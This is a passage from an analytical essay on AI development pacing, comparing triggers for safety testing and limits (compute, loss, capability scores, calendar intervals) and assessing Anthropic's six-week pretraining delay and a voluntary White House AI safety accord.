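Real measures overlap, so the difference would be smaller. A company could reasonably use the first rule to start extra tests, because running them does little harm compared with missing a danger. A rule that stops development would probably need to require agreement between at least two measures.

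A capabilities index is not an exact scale either. The essay *General capability* compares the Epoch Capabilities Index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 is not the same increase in ability as a rise from 115 to 130. The size of a step on the index depends on the statistical model behind it. The essay compares loss to reaction time, which is related to intelligence but does not measure it directly. It also warns that two indexes can show the same acceleration because they share a measurement problem. A company that tracked several indexes could therefore have less independent evidence than the number of indexes suggests.

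These weaknesses make it hard to justify a particular index score as a limit, but they matter less for deciding when to test. Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, so evaluators will also need to study how staff use the models. Lorica likewise argues that the share of development work done by AI, and progress in monitoring it, deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

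### Limiting the compute used for research

None of these measures restricts the experiments companies use to find better methods. Westover and Sheffield's post *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026) starts from a proposal to limit, by law or voluntary commitment, how much compute companies use to improve AI capabilities. It addresses how to decide which work should count toward the limit.

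They want a definition such that restricting the work it covers would slow AI progress substantially, even if companies change or relabel their activities to avoid the limit. They also want experts to largely agree on how to classify a given activity.

The simplest definition that meets these conditions counts everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one because it would let companies use their remaining compute for safety work and keep serving outside users, which spreads both power and knowledge about what the models can do. If this narrower definition proved too hard to apply, they would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

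When a case is unclear, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than exempt work that speeds up progress. For example, a company might train a model to find security flaws and call this safety work, although the training also improved the model's programming. Under their general approach, the compute should count if there is serious doubt about how to classify the work. They also think it doesn't matter how the definition treats activities that use very little compute.

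This kind of limit covers the research behind a training run, which training-run triggers leave out. In the earlier example of agents that discover a better training method, a trigger based only on the final run counts 6 × 10^24 FLOP, while a limit on capabilities research would cover all 1.5 × 10^25. Such a limit would also make it harder to avoid a restriction on one model by moving compute to others, as OpenAI's RL teams did when the company restricted Astra.

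How much a limit slows research depends on whether it covers AI agents' inference compute. In Cotra's simple model, if a company halves its experiment compute and keeps the same labour, research output falls to √0.5, or about 71%, of its previous level. If AI agents do all the labour and the limit halves their inference compute too, output falls to 50%.

The effect would fade as agents improved. In the second case, output would return to its old level once agents did four times as much useful work with the same compute. A fixed limit on research compute would therefore become outdated, as fixed limits on training runs do, and regulators would have to keep lowering it.

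Such a limit would slow the search for better methods, but it would not show when a model had become dangerous, so the company would still need tests. It would also be hard to enforce. A cloud provider usually cannot see what a customer uses compute for, so an inspector would need access to internal records. A discovery made elsewhere could still improve the company's models with almost no extra compute.

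### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run is a useful test of how much such a restriction can achieve. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights first, and it continued smaller-scale research.

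Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of the six weeks.

A simple calculation shows how so much of the delay could disappear. Let raw compute grow by a factor c each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor a. If growth in raw compute stops for D days while research continues at full speed, effective compute falls behind by

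D × ln c / ln(ca)

days. At normal progress, with c and a both equal to 3, a 42-day delay sets the company back 21 days. At doubled progress, with a equal to 27, it sets the company back 10.5 days, because better methods then provide three-quarters of the growth.

This calculation still gives a longer delay than the AI Futures Project's estimate. It assumes the lost growth in compute is permanent, but Anthropic can keep adding chips during the delay and use them to train faster in January. It also considers only one company. If a competitor develops a dangerous capability first, Anthropic's delay does not change the date. An effect of two to three days is therefore plausible only if research continues almost unaffected and Anthropic or its competitors make up most of the lost time.

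The result would be different if Anthropic also stopped capabilities research, or if other developers delayed their runs at the same time. Lorica notes that companies could use the time under a pretraining limit to find better training methods. If Anthropic does this, the model it begins training in January could be more capable than the one it would have trained in December.

The estimate does not cover every possible benefit of the delay. The delay does little to slow progress, but it could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to finish protections that the new model needs. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft of the model's weights even if the next model arrives only a few days later than planned.

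Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This delays a model's use in developing its successors, regardless of how much compute its training took. But 14 days is about half the time Anthropic allowed in 2024 for comprehensive tests and a decision on safeguards. If the tests still take a month, the company will have to extend the wait or start using the model before the tests are finished.

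### What the White House accord requires

One company's delay has little effect if its competitors continue, so an agreement between companies is more attractive. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what it calls "Super Intelligence". The companies committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The audits are both internal and external. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signers.

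The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding. Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the companies agreed to stop at a particular level of loss, compute or capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the accord as an agreement to establish standards and best practices, and said a discussion of perplexity could further its goals. The companies would therefore still have to negotiate any limit. External audits could help them enforce it, provided the auditors can measure unreleased models themselves instead of relying on the companies'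 figures.

### Five possible triggers compared

The table compares the measures by the three conditions for a valid trigger.

| Measure | False negatives | False positives | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | Many: it misses better methods and most gains from early RL | Some: a large run can produce a disappointing model | Long: known approximately before training |
| Effective compute, based on pretraining | Some: it misses RL and longer reasoning | Some: the estimated gain may apply only to certain subjects or sizes of run | Medium: forecasts are possible, but the full gain is known only after pretraining |
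| Pretraining loss | Some: it misses RL and longer reasoning, and developers can make it look worse | Some: it can fall because a model predicts the test text better without becoming more dangerous | Medium: developers can forecast it and measure it before RL |
| Capability scores | Fewer: they include RL, but can miss rare abilities or ones that testers fail to draw out | Some: training aimed at benchmarks can raise scores | Short: final scores are available only after post-training |
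| Calendar interval | Some: a large gain can arrive between two dates | Many when progress is slow | Long for planning, but unrelated to when a new model arrives |

Capability scores are the closest measure of what a safety test is meant to detect, but they are available only late. Testing copies of a model during RL would give more warning. Raw compute gives early warning but tracks capability much less closely.

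Loss is a better trigger than raw compute for starting tests, especially when methods improve quickly. It is not yet suitable as a common hard limit, because companies measure it differently, can manipulate it easily and have not agreed on what would allow them to continue. If a company already tracks loss, effective compute adds little beyond expressing the change in loss as a multiple of an earlier model's compute.

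A calendar interval works best as a backstop. It requires no measurement and applies regardless of what caused a gain, but it has to get shorter when progress speeds up. The pace of progress on Epoch AI's index nearly doubled, so a six-month interval would have to shrink to about three months.
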